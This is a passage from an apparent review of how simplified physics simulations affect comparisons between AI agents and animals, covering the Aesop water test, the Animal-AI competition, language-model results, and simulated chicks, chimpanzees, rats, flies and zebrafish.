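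These controls haven't settled what the birds understand. Experimenters often train birds to drop stones into a tube before they introduce water. A bird may then drop a stone out of habit, see the food come half a centimetre closer and do it again because it worked. It could learn to prefer water to sand in the same way over repeated trials. Laura Hennefield and colleagues reanalysed the published results in 2018 and concluded that trial-and-error learning explained them.

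A simulated agent could help with this dispute, because researchers know everything it has experienced. They could train one purely by reward and see which of the controls it passes. The experiment isn't possible in Animal-AI because the environment has no water, so blocks dropped into an open box would bury the food instead of raising it. The sphere's inability to pick up stones is a minor obstacle, since it could push the blocks off a ledge into the box.

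Here too, a designer could script the one effect the test needs. For example, whenever an object enters the tube, the script could raise the food by the object's outer volume divided by the tube's cross-section. The table compares this rule with real physics for objects with an outer volume of 10 cm³ each.

| Object and tube | Real rise | Scripted rise |
|---|---|---|
| Solid stone, 20 cm² tube of water | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
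| Solid stone, 40 cm² tube of water | 0.25 cm | 0.25 cm |
| Foam block with a tenth of water's density | 0.05 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Open wire cage containing 1 cm³ of metal | 0.05 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Solid stone, 20 cm² tube of sand | 0 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Solid stone, one of two joined 20 cm² tubes | 0.25 cm in both | 0.5 cm in one |

The script handles the basic task and the wider tube, but it gets the other four cases wrong. An agent trained with it would have no reason to prefer stones to foam or water to sand, and researchers might mistake this for a failure to understand. The script may also have loopholes. If it raises the food each time a stone enters but never lowers it when a stone leaves, an agent that can retrieve stones could raise the food by dropping the same one in repeatedly.

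A particle liquid would produce most of these effects without separate rules. Water 10 centimetres deep in the narrow tube has a volume of 200 cm³, which takes 25,000 particles of the size used for RoboWorld's wine, about a quarter of the number in one of its bottles. The objects would still need accurate shapes. If the engine wraps the wire cage in a convex hull, the cage displaces 10 cm³ of water like a solid stone, which is the same error as in the script.

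### The 2019 competition

The first large set of results comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, in which 60 teams trained agents over four months in 2019. The teams could build any training arenas they liked, but the 900 test arenas were secret. Crosby and colleagues compared the entries with a simple program that adds up the colours on each side of the camera image and steers towards food and away from danger. These are the percentages of tests passed in seven of the twelve categories:

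| Category (number of tests) | Simple program | Best entry | Average of entries that beat the program overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks (162) | 56.7 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| Choices in Y-shaped mazes (69) | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Detours around obstacles (45) | 0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Radial mazes (54) | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
| Support and gravity (27) | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Object permanence (90) | 0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
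| Tool use (126) | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |

The object permanence tests check whether an agent still looks for food that has gone out of sight. The tool-use category includes the string and trap-tube tasks, and the best entry in that category passed 12 of 126 tests. Across all 900 tests, the simple program passed about 28%, and a slightly more elaborate one that Crosby wrote passed 34%. The best entries passed about 40%, a surprisingly small gain from months of training over a few rules about colour.

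On the gravity tests, the agents' average score was below that of the simple program. When the organisers watched the agents, they found that many didn't recognise food in the top half of their view, presumably because the teams had trained them mostly with food on the ground. The simple program didn't have this weakness because it responds to the colour of food wherever it appears. More realistic gravity wouldn't have helped these agents, but training arenas with food on high ledges probably would have.

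Denys Makoviichuk trained the winning entry with a small reward for moving upwards. The agent began to seek out ramps, which helped in the tests that required them.

### Later agents, children and language models

Voudouris and colleagues later trained two standard reinforcement learning programs in the arena for 25 million steps each. PPO improves a policy directly from experience, while Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict what will happen next. Unlike the competitors, both had access to a third of the test arenas during training. Dreamer-v3 would still have finished only 25th out of 64. PPO would have finished 61st, one place below a program that acts at random.

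Makoviichuk's winning agent was also trained with a form of PPO, and not on the tests themselves. It received sharper images, trained for nearly three times as many steps, and used arenas that its designer had improved after watching its mistakes. The two agents finished first and 61st, although they were based on the same method and used essentially the same kind of simulated physics. Software changes between versions probably don't account for much of the difference.

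A smaller experiment changed only the order of training on a task where the agent had to press a button to release food. One Dreamer-v3 agent started from random points throughout, while another started directly in front of the button and later from further away. After two million training steps each, the second agent did significantly better. PPO never learned to press the button without the easier starts, and with them it solved a few cases, though not clearly more than chance.

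Human players provide another check, because they face the same physics and controls. Crosby passed every test when playing by hand, so all of them can be passed, at least by someone who knows how they work. In a separate study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 played 40 of the tests and did better than the best competition agents in most areas. The agents were better at simply collecting food and about equal at choosing between rewards. The children also found object permanence, counting and tool use difficult.

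The children had spent years pushing real boxes and looking for real toys behind sofas before they saw Animal-AI, so their results can't show what an agent could learn inside the arena. If that experience is what helps them, poor physics in the training world could still be part of the reason agents do worse.

Language models also have knowledge from outside the simulation. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models passed some of the simplest tests but did worse than the children at every level. Showing the models an illustrated example of a solved arena made no consistent difference to their results.

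The controls caused part of the problem. A model wrote short commands such as "turn 47 degrees" or "go 20 units", and received a new picture only after the agent had carried them out. The program rounds turns down to a multiple of 6 degrees, so 47 becomes 42. Over 20 units, that error puts the agent 1.75 units off course, enough to miss a food sphere its own size. A child can correct the same error while moving. Mecattaf and colleagues often saw models line up almost correctly and just miss. A model that turned fully around could also miss food it had passed partway through the turn.

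These models are now more than two years old, and current ones might do much better, especially with finer controls. Results still depend on how a model connects to the test. *CheeseBench*, a 2026 benchmark that converts published rodent experiments into text, found that interface settings alone could move one model's success rate from 20% to 57%. When Anthropic tested models that control a simulator directly, it paused the simulator between their replies, because many attempts would otherwise have failed just from slow reactions.

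### Which failures could physics explain?

Simplified physics fully explains why agents in Animal-AI never learn to raise water with stones, but it explains much less about why they fail other tests. Walls in a detour test block the agent much as real walls would, and food behind a screen stays where it is. Language models also struggle on tests that involve no physics engine. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, published in 2025, presents many of its tasks as either text or images, and the models of that time scored near chance on several classic animal tests.

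The arena's physics is most likely to matter in tool-use tests. An off-centre push turns a block as well as moving it, and a spherical agent touches the block at only one point, so it can't easily steer a tool. All objects have high friction, which limits how far a block slides after a push. These features may make it rare for an agent to succeed by trial and error. However, giving the agent a better hand would address most of this difficulty, while simulating materials better would not.

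Shanahan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning agents often respond to patterns of pixels instead of recognising solid objects that they could push, lift or look behind. Animal-AI makes this easy, because food normally keeps the same few colours. A world in which food can float, sink into sand or be hidden in a crumpled cloth might give an agent more reason to learn about objects, or just more patterns to memorise. Nobody seems to have trained the same agent in Animal-AI with and without such materials, so it's unclear which would happen.

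### Simple physics as a first step

Shanahan and colleagues hold that the common sense of humans and other animals rests on an understanding of objects, space and causes. Their paper concentrates on solid objects, but they say a fuller account would include liquids, smoke, sand, and deformable things such as string, paper and clothing. Even solid objects need more variety than Animal-AI offers. They suggest that an agent should encounter shells that crack, lids that unscrew and packets that tear in order to learn what a container is. In 2020, they thought that physics engines could already support such worlds, but that nobody had used them to train agents on a large scale.

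Crosby, who co-wrote that paper, also defends Animal-AI's simple physics and spherical body, arguing that current agents need tests they have some hope of passing and that a complicated body adds reasons for failure unrelated to the ability being tested. Crosby thinks what an agent can do to its surroundings matters more than how closely its body resembles an animal's. More complex bodies can be added once agents pass the simpler tests. Beyret and colleagues gave a similar reason for the original design.

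The two positions mostly differ over timing. The competition supports starting simply, because agents that can't find their way round a transparent wall are unlikely to benefit from a task involving a tube of water. It gives weaker support for leaving out water until agents have mastered everything else. Pouring and string pulling don't obviously depend on counting food or remembering a maze, and an agent could practise them separately. An agent trained only with rigid blocks might also learn habits it later has to unlearn, such as assuming that anything it can push will keep its shape.

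Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz started by changing the agent's body to one with four legs, whose joints it has to coordinate just to reach food. One test places the agent on rough ground, and in another it knocks over a plank to make a bridge across a trench. The tests still involve no liquids or ropes. The paper reports no results from trained agents, so it doesn't show whether legs make the tests more informative or merely harder.

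### Do minds use something like a game engine?

The case for simple physics would be stronger if animals and people relied on simplified physics too. Tomer Ullman and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people predict everyday events by running rough mental simulations, much as a game engine does. Like an engine, the mind might replace a complicated shape with a simple one and ignore objects that aren't moving. If so, the same shortcuts that could make a game engine bad at predicting how a stack of boxes falls could also make it a fairly good model of what a person expects.

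Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued in 2016 that simulation can account for only part of everyday physical reasoning. A simulation needs exact shapes, positions and amounts, but people often reach a firm conclusion without them. Someone who shakes a sealed bottle knows that the water will stay inside, whatever the bottle's shape and however the water splashes. They can infer this from a general rule about closed containers, without simulating the splashing.

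The Aesop test could involve either kind of reasoning. Predicting that six stones will be enough requires something like a calculation of volumes, while choosing water over sand requires only the rule that stones make water rise. Most of the controls involve a choice, so a bird could pass them without simulating anything.

Neither theory justifies leaving liquids out. People have expectations about water as well as boxes, and Christopher Bates and colleagues modelled the ones about water in 2019 with a particle simulation. If Ullman and colleagues are right, an agent may need only a rough simulation of water to acquire similar expectations. It needs to encounter many kinds of container and material if Davis and Marcus are right, to learn rules that hold for all of them. On both views, adding roughly simulated water to an arena like Animal-AI would probably improve an agent's everyday physical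 reasoning more than making block collisions more accurate.

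## Simulated agents compared with real animals

An agent in Animal-AI and a crow in a laboratory work with different apparatus, so a difference in their scores could have many causes. Some researchers have made the test conditions more alike by copying an animal's living space in a simulation. Others let the animal itself play in a virtual world, or simulate the animal's body.

People who say that simulation "transfers" to animals can mean several things:

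- **Matching behaviour:** the simulated agent does what the animal does under the same conditions.
- **Predicting a new result:** the simulation leads researchers to expect something about the animal, and they then find it.
- **Working in real surroundings:** a skill developed in simulation succeeds where the animal would use it.

A simulated agent can match an animal's movement even when the simulated physics is inaccurate. For example, a simulated fish could follow a real fish's path exactly in badly simulated water, but a robot with the same controller could fail in a river.

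### Chicks and agents raised in the same chamber

Newborn chicks imprint, becoming attached to an object they see early in life and staying close to it. They can walk on their first day, so Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University can control everything they see from hatching. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from an experiment that Wood published in 2013. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each grew up alone in a white plastic chamber with screens on two opposite walls. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one on a screen, rocking through 60 degrees.

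In the imprinting trials, one screen showed this object and the other was blank. In the recognition trials, one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour from the old angle. The unfamiliar object was usually the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before, so the chick had to recognise the familiar object itself to choose correctly.

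Pak and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in Unity and trained 312 agents in it for a million steps each. An agent could move forwards or backwards and turn, and it saw through one forward-facing camera. The researchers rewarded it for novelty, not for approaching the object. They calculated novelty in three ways, for example by how badly the agent predicted what it would see next.

| | Chicks | Agents |
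|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object instead of the blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the old view.

To judge agreement, Pak and colleagues drew a "noise band" around the chicks' average:

band = chicks' average ± average distance of one chick from that average

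For imprinting, the band extends at most 7 percentage points either side of 88%, and the best of the three kinds of agent averaged 67%. Even an average inside the band wouldn't be enough to show that the agents behaved like chicks. If three quarters of the agents never left the object and the rest wandered at random, they would average 87.5%, although no chick did either. Pak and colleagues therefore also compared individuals, and found that the agents differed from one another far more than the chicks did, even though all the agents had the same network design.

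Physics probably doesn't explain this gap. The chicks, like the agents, saw the objects as pictures on a screen, and the rest of the chamber was mostly a flat floor and walls. The food would have been the hardest thing to simulate. The laboratory fed the chicks grain because a heap of it has no fixed shape and doesn't behave like a solid object, as its *Computational origins of shape perception* explains. The agents didn't eat, and Pak and colleagues didn't test them under different physics.

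Pak and colleagues also doubt that the agents' vision was at fault, and suspect that the weak part is their memory, decision-making or control of action. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, networks that learned from similarly limited images did recognise objects from new angles. But recognising an object is only part of the agents' task. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) used 80,000 images per condition, collected by a virtual chick that turned its head at random, so the networks being tested never had to decide where to go.

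The reward may also matter. Chicks approach an object because it is familiar to them, while the agents earned reward for novelty. An agent may have stayed near the rocking object only because a moving image is harder to predict than a white wall. If so, even the 37% of agents that imprinted did so for a different reason than the chicks.

### Chimpanzees in a virtual park

An animal and an artificial agent can face the same physics if the animal enters the simulation. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) navigate to find hidden fruit in a virtual environment*, Allritz, Call and colleagues (2022) let six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo explore a virtual park on a touchscreen. When a chimpanzee touched a spot on the virtual ground, the view moved towards that spot at 2.5 metres per second. The experimenter gave the chimpanzee a real piece of fruit each time it collected a virtual one.

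The park was 100 metres square and built in Unity, with trees, rocks, hills and a lake. Its physics was minimal. Rocks, walls and the lake bounced the player back by half a metre, and the player could walk through bushes. A chimpanzee playing in the park couldn't wade, climb or shake a branch.

All six learned to find fruit under a particular tree, including from new starting points. The researchers measured how direct their routes were:

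linearity = length of the best route / length of the route taken

When the fruit was in view at the start, each chimpanzee's median score was at least 0.99. When only the top of the tree was visible, the medians ranged from 0.58 to 0.88. An earlier field study measured an average of 0.85 for wild chimpanzees travelling off familiar trails to food they could not see. Allritz and colleagues think it is too early to conclude from this overlap that the same mental processes are involved.

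In the final test, the fruit was sometimes behind a hill instead of under the tree, and the chimpanzees found it in 33 of 72 trials without a hint. One male, Alex, usually headed almost straight for the hill once he could have seen that the tree was empty. Two others regularly walked to the empty tree first, continued to the park wall and spotted the fruit from there. Linearity can't distinguish a fixed detour like this from aimless wandering of the same length. If the best route is 60 metres and two chimpanzees each walk 100, both score 0.6.

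A low linearity score can also mislead, because detours take a chimpanzee at a touchscreen little extra time or effort. A direct walk from the furthest starting point in the first phase took about 30 seconds. At a linearity of 0.58, the same trip takes about 52 seconds, well within the 150 seconds allowed, and doesn't tire the chimpanzee. Allritz and colleagues recommend that future tests penalize inefficient routes more heavily.

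The park also lacks cues that chimpanzees use in a forest. The chimpanzees can't smell the fruit, hear little apart from footsteps and reward sounds, and don't feel their own bodies walking and turning. Human players get lost more easily in virtual worlds on a screen than in real places, possibly because they don't feel themselves moving either. Allritz and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the same kinds of navigation in both settings before treating one as a substitute for the other.

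In 2014, Francine Dolins and colleagues gave chimpanzees and people the same virtual mazes, and the chimpanzees' routes were about as efficient as those of children aged 3 to 6. The later park study didn't include an artificial agent, but researchers could add one because the design allows it and the software is freely available from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. The chimpanzees would still have real-world experience, as did the children who played Animal-AI.

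More recent studies at the zoo have used virtual worlds to investigate social abilities. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* appeared in 2025. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* followed in September 2026. Given that result, an experimenter who simplified a simulation by replacing a virtual animal with a moving block might wrongly conclude that chimpanzees can't recognise a living thing on a screen.

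### A virtual rat

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, simulated a rat's body in MuJoCo. They filmed real rats moving freely for 607 hours while recording from neurons in the motor cortex or the striatum, two brain areas involved in movement. Software tracked 23 points on each rat's body, and a neural network learned to make the virtual body copy the rats' movements. The network received the rat's next movements, up to a fifth of a second ahead, and the virtual body's current state, and it set the torques at 38 joints.

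The reward rose as the virtual rat came closer to the recording. One of its five parts was

reward = exp(−100 × distance²)

where the distance is the horizontal gap, in metres, between the centres of mass of the two bodies. A virtual rat that is 1 centimetre off earns 0.99, and one that is 10 centimetres off earns 0.37. The network also copied movements that it hadn't trained on. Its position drifted over time, so the program reset the virtual rat whenever it strayed too far.

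The network had been trained to match the rat's movements, so the researchers also tested whether its internal activity resembled activity in the rat's brain. They predicted how often each real neuron fired in periods of 20 milliseconds, using either the network's activity or measurements of the rat's movement, and checked the predictions on recordings they had held back. For most neurons, the network's activity gave better predictions than the rat's joint angles, speeds or estimated forces did. Aldarondo and colleagues take this as evidence that the two brain areas help determine which forces will produce a desired movement.

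The virtual rat has no muscles, and torques act directly on its joints. The researchers hung Cheerios from strings in the real arena to encourage the rats to stand up, but the imitation task they describe includes neither. When a real rat tugged at a Cheerio, the virtual rat would have made the same movement without the pull of the string, so the calculated torques would have been slightly wrong.

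Aldarondo and colleagues tested the effect of changing the body's physics by training new networks on bodies with between half and twice the normal mass, and on others with the normal total mass but a lighter or heavier head. Many of these networks were worse at copying the rats and at predicting the activity of the rats' neurons. This is good evidence that the match with the brain depends partly on a realistic body. They varied only the masses, so the results don't show whether friction or the softness of the ground matters.

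On the missing muscles, the researchers reply that torques were sufficient for their aims and that it will be interesting to see what muscles add. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, have since turned the approach into a general software library for simulating animal movement. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* uses this library with a model of a mouse's front leg that includes muscles.

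### A fruit fly with simplified air and sticky feet

A flying insect depends on the air for nearly all of its support and steering. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a fly in MuJoCo from microscope images, using 67 rigid parts with a total mass of just under a milligram. The simulated wings are stiff, whereas real wings bend. A formula calculates the air's force on each wing from its shape and current motion. The formula treats the surrounding air as still, so a simulated wing never runs into the swirling air that a real wing's previous beat would leave behind.

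To make up for the missing effects, the researchers replayed the recorded wingbeats of a hovering fly and adjusted the formula until the lift roughly balanced the simulated fly's weight. They then trained a controller to follow 216 recorded flights and tested it on 56 others. The simulated fly's median position error was 0.25 millimetres, less than a tenth of its body length.

The wing movements are a more independent check, because the reward didn't depend on matching the recorded wing angles. The simulated wings moved much as real wings do, but this was partly because the controller only adjusted a wingbeat recorded from a real fly. Real flies changed their wingbeat frequency by up to 40 beats per second during manoeuvres, while the simulated fly changed it by no more than about 10. We can't infer much about the simulated air from this difference either, because the program kept the frequency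 within a 10% range centred on 218 beats per second.

Vaxenburg and colleagues also changed the strength of drag and lift by up to 20% and trained new controllers. The fly still flew well, and they conclude that these values don't need fine-tuning. But the result also means that an accurate flight path is weak evidence for accurate air. Lift grows roughly with the square of wing speed, so if the simulated lift is 20% too weak, the wings can compensate by moving about 12% faster:

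1 / √0.8 ≈ 1.12

The body can follow the same path in both cases, even though the air forces and wing movements differ. Since each controller was trained in the same air it was tested in, the experiment doesn't show how a controller would perform if the air suddenly changed.

For walking, the difficulty was the feet. Flies can walk on walls and ceilings because their feet stick, and MuJoCo had no suitable way to simulate this. The researchers added a force that pulls each foot against the surface, up to the fly's own weight per leg. On a slope of angle θ, a fly of weight W can stand without slipping if

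W sin θ ≤ μ (W cos θ + A)

where A is the total adhesion of its feet and μ is the friction coefficient, which was 1 in the simulation. Without adhesion, the fly would slip on any slope steeper than 45 degrees. On a slope of 72 degrees, the steepest in the training terrain, it needs adhesion equal to about 64% of its weight.

The simulated fly learned to switch on adhesion when a foot was on the ground, and to use more of it on steeper slopes, although nothing in the reward encouraged this. The researchers had no measurements of adhesion in real legs, so nobody yet knows whether real flies do the same.

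The simulated fly also kept about as many feet on the ground as real flies do, averaging 3.9 at 1 centimetre per second and 3.1 at 4 centimetres per second. This match is less impressive because the walking reward included copying real flies' leg movements. The paper gives the median position error for walking as 0.4 centimetres, which is longer than the fly itself. The text describes the tracking as accurate, so "centimetres" may be a misprint for "millimetres".

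### A zebrafish model in a real river

When a current carries a young zebrafish along, the riverbed appears to slide past beneath it, and the fish swims in the direction the scenery moves, which keeps it roughly in place. *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors* (Liu, Loring and colleagues, 2025) describes simZFish, a simulation of the fish's body, eyes and surroundings that reproduces this behaviour. The team based its control circuits on existing knowledge of the zebrafish brain instead of training a policy by reward. According to Neurobriefs (2026), the model predicted that certain neurons exist, and the team then found them in real fish.

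The team also built an 80-centimetre robot with two cameras, a motorised tail and the same circuits. Tomorrow's World Today reports that the robot held its position against the current in the Chamberonne, a river in Lausanne. Auke Ijspeert, one of the researchers, argues in Wevolver's *Roboticists reverse engineer zebrafish navigation* that vision alone is therefore enough, in principle, for a zebrafish to stay in place. An experiment on live fish couldn't establish this, because nobody can remove every sense except vision.

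The river test replaced simulated water with real water, but at a very different scale. How water flows around a swimmer depends on the Reynolds number:

Reynolds number = speed × length / viscosity

Viscosity here means kinematic viscosity, which is about one millionth of a square metre per second for water. A 4-millimetre larva swimming at 2 centimetres per second has a Reynolds number of about 80, while an 80-centimetre robot moving at 20 centimetres per second has one of about 160,000. Viscous drag therefore stops the larva soon after its tail stops moving, whereas the robot keeps gliding.

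The circuits worked in such different conditions, which suggests that they don't depend on precise water physics. This makes sense because the robot keeps correcting its position by what it sees, like an agent that pushes a box until it sees the box touch the wall. For the same reason, the river test provides little evidence about whether simZFish calculates a larva's swimming correctly.

*Functional connectivity constrained simulations of visuomotor circuits in zebrafish* later improved the model's response to scenery moving at varying speeds by using measurements from real fish to set the strengths of connections in its simulated brain. Researchers at Brown University have taken a different approach with a virtual zebrafish that swims against a current as a goal of its own, without previous training. Leo Kozachkov, one of the researchers, told Schrafft in *Embodied AI* that it is the first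 model of its kind to reproduce brain behaviour entirely by pursuing such a goal.

### Which kind of transfer each study supports

| Study | Matching behaviour | Predicting a new result | Working in real surroundings | Change in physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues, chick | Partly, in a minority of agents | Not tested | Not tested | None |
| Allritz and colleagues, chimpanzee | No artificial agent, but real chimpanzees' virtual routes partly resembled wild ones | Not tested | Not tested | None |
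| Aldarondo and colleagues, rat | Yes, after training to imitate | Partly, for neural recordings held back from fitting | Not tested | Mass of body and head |
| Vaxenburg and colleagues, fly | Yes, after training to imitate | Not tested | Not tested | Drag and lift |
| Liu and colleagues, zebrafish | Yes | Yes, neurons later found in fish | Partly, with a much larger robot | Real water instead of simulated |

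The zebrafish predictions faced a harder test than the rat predictions. Aldarondo and colleagues used some of their neural recordings to link the network's activity to each neuron, then predicted the remaining recordings. This shows that the link holds for new moments of behaviour, but they already knew the neurons were there. The simZFish team looked for neurons that their model predicted would exist, so the model had more chance of being wrong.

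In the five studies, no policy learned by reward worked outside simulation in an animal's surroundings. The robot fish comes closest, but its designers supplied its circuits rather than training them by reward.

When an agent fails to match an animal, the cause may be something the animal had before the experiment began. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that chicks developed object permanence even when they grew up in chambers where the only objects were virtual and behaved unnaturally. Nothing in the same chamber would lead an agent that learns only from reward to develop it, and more realistic physics in the test wouldn't help. The agent would need either different experience or some built-in knowledge of objects.

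A missing sense is easier to check. Suppose a rat finds food behind a screen and a simulated rat doesn't. The real rat may have smelled the food. Researchers can put the same scent behind every screen and test the rat again. If its score drops to the agent's level, smell explains the difference, and they can't use the original comparison to tell whether either one remembers hidden objects. To check touch, they can let the rat see an object without reaching it, or give the agent simulated whiskers.
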